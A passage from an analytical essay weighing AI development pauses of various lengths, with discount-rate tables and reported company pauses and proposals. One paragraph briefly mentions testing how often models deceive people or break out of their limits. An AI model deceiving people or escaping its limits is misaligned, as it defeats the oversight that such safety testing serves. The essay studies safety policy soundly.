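| Halves every two years | 12 years | 5.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Halves every five years | 24 years | 7.2 years | 8 months |
| Falls from 20% to 19% in five years, then continues at that pace | 79 years | none | none |

The opponent's doubt is enough reason to reject a pause for someone who discounts at 1% or more, but it gives someone who does not discount at all a reason to wait longer, provided the risk keeps falling. To persuade that second person not to pause, the opponent would have to show that progress will soon stop altogether or that civilisation is in much more danger from other causes. With a background hazard of 1% a year, even someone who does not discount would launch at once in the last case.

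The supporter in that debate would accept a year's delay if it removed at least 0.1 percentage points of risk. The supporter requires that much mainly out of fear that a war or pandemic during the delay would leave less careful people in charge of AI. A five-year pause that halved a 20% risk would remove two points a year, 20 times the minimum. Someone with the same minimum could still reject the pause if they believed it would remove less than half a point over the five years.

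Researchers could learn something about how much safety a delay buys by holding a model's capabilities fixed while they work on its safety, and counting how often it still deceives people or breaks out of its limits in unfamiliar tests. Amodei's view would gain support if serious failures halved within months and stayed rare in the next, more capable model. The opponent's view would look better if every new model brought the failures back. Even if the failures that researchers know how to detect became less common, the chance of catastrophe might not fall by as much.

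A small trial of this kind may already be under way. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. The result would be more convincing if outsiders judged it, and Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

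### The lengths now on offer

A pause's official length can be very different from the delay it causes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. In the AI Futures Project's model, this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months.

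Delays this short can be justified at almost any discount rate. Even at ρ = 3%, a three-day delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 20% launch risk by 0.02 percentage points. The staff who move to safety work may achieve that much, since they could do six weeks of it while delaying the launch by only three days.

The two sides disagree about larger delays. In his second essay, Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The newsletter post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that he asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems help with the research. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown such as Plan A in the group's *AI 2040*. If China insisted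 on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) groups Plan A with similar proposals for a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. If a pause proves impossible, he would have the most safety-minded companies use their lead over the others, perhaps two to six months, for safety research just before superintelligence arrives.

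The next table gives the highest rate of pure time preference at which each length of delay would be worthwhile, assuming an initial launch risk of 20% and a background hazard of 0.1%. Ten years stands for Lifland's "many years" and thirty for "decades". The figures leave out the value of life during the delay, so the true limits are somewhat higher.

| Delay | Risk falls to 19% | Risk falls to 10% | Risk falls to 1% |
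|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (spending a lead) | 2.4% | 23.5% | 42.5% |
| 2 years (Amodei) | 0.5% | 5.8% | 10.6% |
| 5 years | 0.15% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 30 years (a pause of decades) | none | 0.3% | 0.6% |

If ten years of work would bring the risk down to 1%, and anything shorter would help little, even someone using Nordhaus's 1.5% rate should support Lifland's plan. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long it takes to learn to build superintelligence safely, and that could explain their different conclusions even if they value future generations equally.

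The discount rate matters more if two years of work would remove only part of the risk. Suppose the work would lower the risk to 10%. At ρ = 0, waiting another eight years is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a further 0.7 percentage points. At ρ = 1%, it must lower the risk by 8.3 points, which is nearly all of the remaining risk. A pause of decades is hard to justify at any discount rate above about 0.5%, unless life without AI is also very good.

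Someone who counts only people alive today and doesn't discount could also accept a ten-year pause that halved the risk. But for them a thirty-year pause would be worse than launching now, even if it made AI perfectly safe, because more than a fifth of people alive today would die before it ended.

A delay that fits within the American lead would be much easier to arrange and enforce than one of a decade or more, which would need China's agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could already make its own companies slow down, with little preparation. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also presents domestic rules as more promising than international ones, though it presents neither as very promising.

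### Whether people would start again

All these figures assume that the pause ends. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that it probably would not. In this account, Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and a rapid rise in investment drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so a pause would frighten investors away, and they would be hard to win back.

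Even if this is right, it suggests a long delay rather than a permanent end, since chips would keep improving. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a hundredfold increase would take about 13 years at constant spending. It is also unclear why investors would avoid a technology that had become safer and was still enormously profitable.

A legal ban could last longer than a slump. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a pause has a considerable chance of becoming an indefinite ban, and compares it with the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit. Nobody knows whether governments will ever lift those bans. But a ban on advanced AI would face more pressure to end than the ban on cloning, because it would deny cures and income to almost everyone, while few people lose much by being unable to clone themselves. Every government would also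 know that a rival might restart first.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, similarly argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares the worry that a pause would never end to that of someone on fire who refuses to let others put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. This is a good reply to the idea that society would lose interest. It is weaker against a ban enforced by a powerful international body, because people could still want AI but be unable to build it.

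How much the risk of a permanent pause matters depends on the discount rate. Suppose AI would make life twice as good and lower the background hazard from 0.1% a year to one in a million. With no discounting, a successful launch is worth a million years of life with AI. If people give up AI forever, they can expect another thousand years at half the quality, worth only 500 years with AI. They lose 99.95% of the value, so a 1% chance that a pause never ends is almost as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. At a discount rate of ρ = 1%, the two futures are worth about 100 and 45 years, so a permanent pause is only about half as bad as extinction.

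The table compares a permanent ban with one that ends in a safe launch after a century.

| ρ | Value lost in a century-long ban | Value lost in a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 75% |
| 1% | 36% | 55% |
| 3% | 49% | 52% |

At ρ = 3%, a century-long ban is nearly as bad as a permanent one. People who give all generations equal weight could tolerate a hundred-year ban, but they have more reason than anyone to fear a permanent one. For them, a five-year pause that halved a 20% launch risk would be worthwhile only if the chance of its never ending were below about 11%. If the pause cut the risk by just one percentage point, that limit would fall to about 0.7%. Permanently abandoning advanced AI would be much less serious if humanity could become equally safe without it, because the loss would then be only half the value of the future, even with no discounting.

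The best evidence on whether a pause would become permanent would be a record of how temporary bans on valuable technologies have ended, rather than a few examples of bans that lasted. So far, the only pauses in AI have been short ones by single companies. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks and then released it to a limited group of users. The company's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September. A company that pauses on its own can resume whenever it likes.

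### Other ways a pause can fail

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most correspond to a change in one term of the launch model.

| What goes wrong | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Rules create paperwork without reducing the real dangers, or the pause comes too early to be useful | Time passes but the launch risk stays the same |
| Development moves to secret programmes, armed forces or less careful countries | The launch risk rises |
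| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps forward when the pause ends | The launch risk rises |
| People face the dangers of existing AI for longer, or a recession and accusations of cheating lead to conflict | The background hazard rises |
| Governments build a system of control that turns totalitarian, or never lift the ban | The future is worth less |

A campaign could also backfire without producing a pause. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore the next warning. Leading companies might also unite against the campaign and sideline safety researchers.

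Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, so the list doesn't show that a pause would be a mistake. A pause could be worthwhile even if some of them occurred. With discounting at ρ = 1%, a five-year pause must cut a 20% risk by 4.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If safety research alone would cut it by ten points, a sudden leap in AI afterwards could add back up to 5.5 points before the pause became a loss. With no discounting, it could add back up to 9.6 points.

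*AI pause the case for ASAP* responds to the danger of pausing too early by arguing that nobody can stop AI development at exactly the right moment, and that a pause now would make a later one more likely by showing that pausing is possible. Amodei's objection to the 2023 proposal is also much weaker now that researchers have capable models to study.

A company could make its pause conditional to keep careless rivals from taking over. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a plan in which one company stops its largest training runs, and possibly its smaller capability research too, and moves the staff to safety and product work. If the others don't follow, it resumes training, having lost a few months of its lead. Irving admits that the evidence of whether rivals are responding would be ambiguous, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

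Christiano raises a problem for the late pause that Bostrom favours. Researchers learn most once they have the dangerous system, but by then it is worth stealing. If a developer holds back a very powerful model for safety reasons, Christiano sees a good chance that the model or the methods behind it will leak. A thief would probably be less careful, and waiting would then be too risky for the developer. Researchers learn less from an early pause, but it is easier to maintain. Better security would make the late pause safer. Anthropic says it now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

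The pauses that could last long enough to satisfy Lifland are also the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom thinks this risk is smallest when a leading company uses up its own lead by pausing, greater under a government moratorium, and greatest under a strict global ban, which would leave nowhere for development to continue. He describes a compromise in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

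### Waiting to learn when harm is permanent

A delay can be valuable even if it does nothing to make AI safer, because people may find out how dangerous AI is before a government risks a catastrophe it cannot undo. A government that waits can still launch the AI later.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be very harmful. Industries that adopt it may be unable to switch back, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the gains in productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all the harm.

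Their model fits harms that people can survive and learn from. The Irish Times column gives the example of thalidomide, a drug whose terrible effects led Britain to regulate medicines properly in the 1960s. Nobody could learn from extinction, and years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a system that nobody has built yet. People would have to learn about the gravest risks from tests before launch.

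An example shows what such tests could be worth. Suppose the launch risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, which averages 20%. Two years of testing would reveal which figure is correct but would not change the risk. If the risk is 39%, ten more years of work would reduce it to 1%. The table shows the expected value of three plans as a share of the value of a successful launch today, assuming a background hazard of 0.1%.

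| ρ | Launch now | Wait 12 years whatever happens | Test for two years, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% | 80% | 87% | 92% |
| 3% | 80% | 68% | 81% |
| 5% | 80% | 54% | 72% |

Someone who doesn't discount gains little from the tests, because they can accept the wait needed to prepare for the worse case. At ρ = 3%, waiting 12 years is worse than launching now, but testing first is slightly better than launching now. At 5%, even two years is too long to wait for the test results.

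Irreversibility can also count against delay. People who die while waiting for a cure cannot be brought back, and a pause that never ends permanently rules out a future with AI. A short pause with a clear way to end it keeps both options open better than an immediate launch or an indefinite ban.

The example also assumes that the tests are accurate. If they can't tell a 1% risk from a 39% risk, the two years are wasted. Developers could check the tests by publishing predictions of how a model will fail, releasing it to limited groups of users, and comparing the predictions with what happens. Tests that repeatedly missed serious failures in today's systems would be a poor reason to trust a more powerful one.
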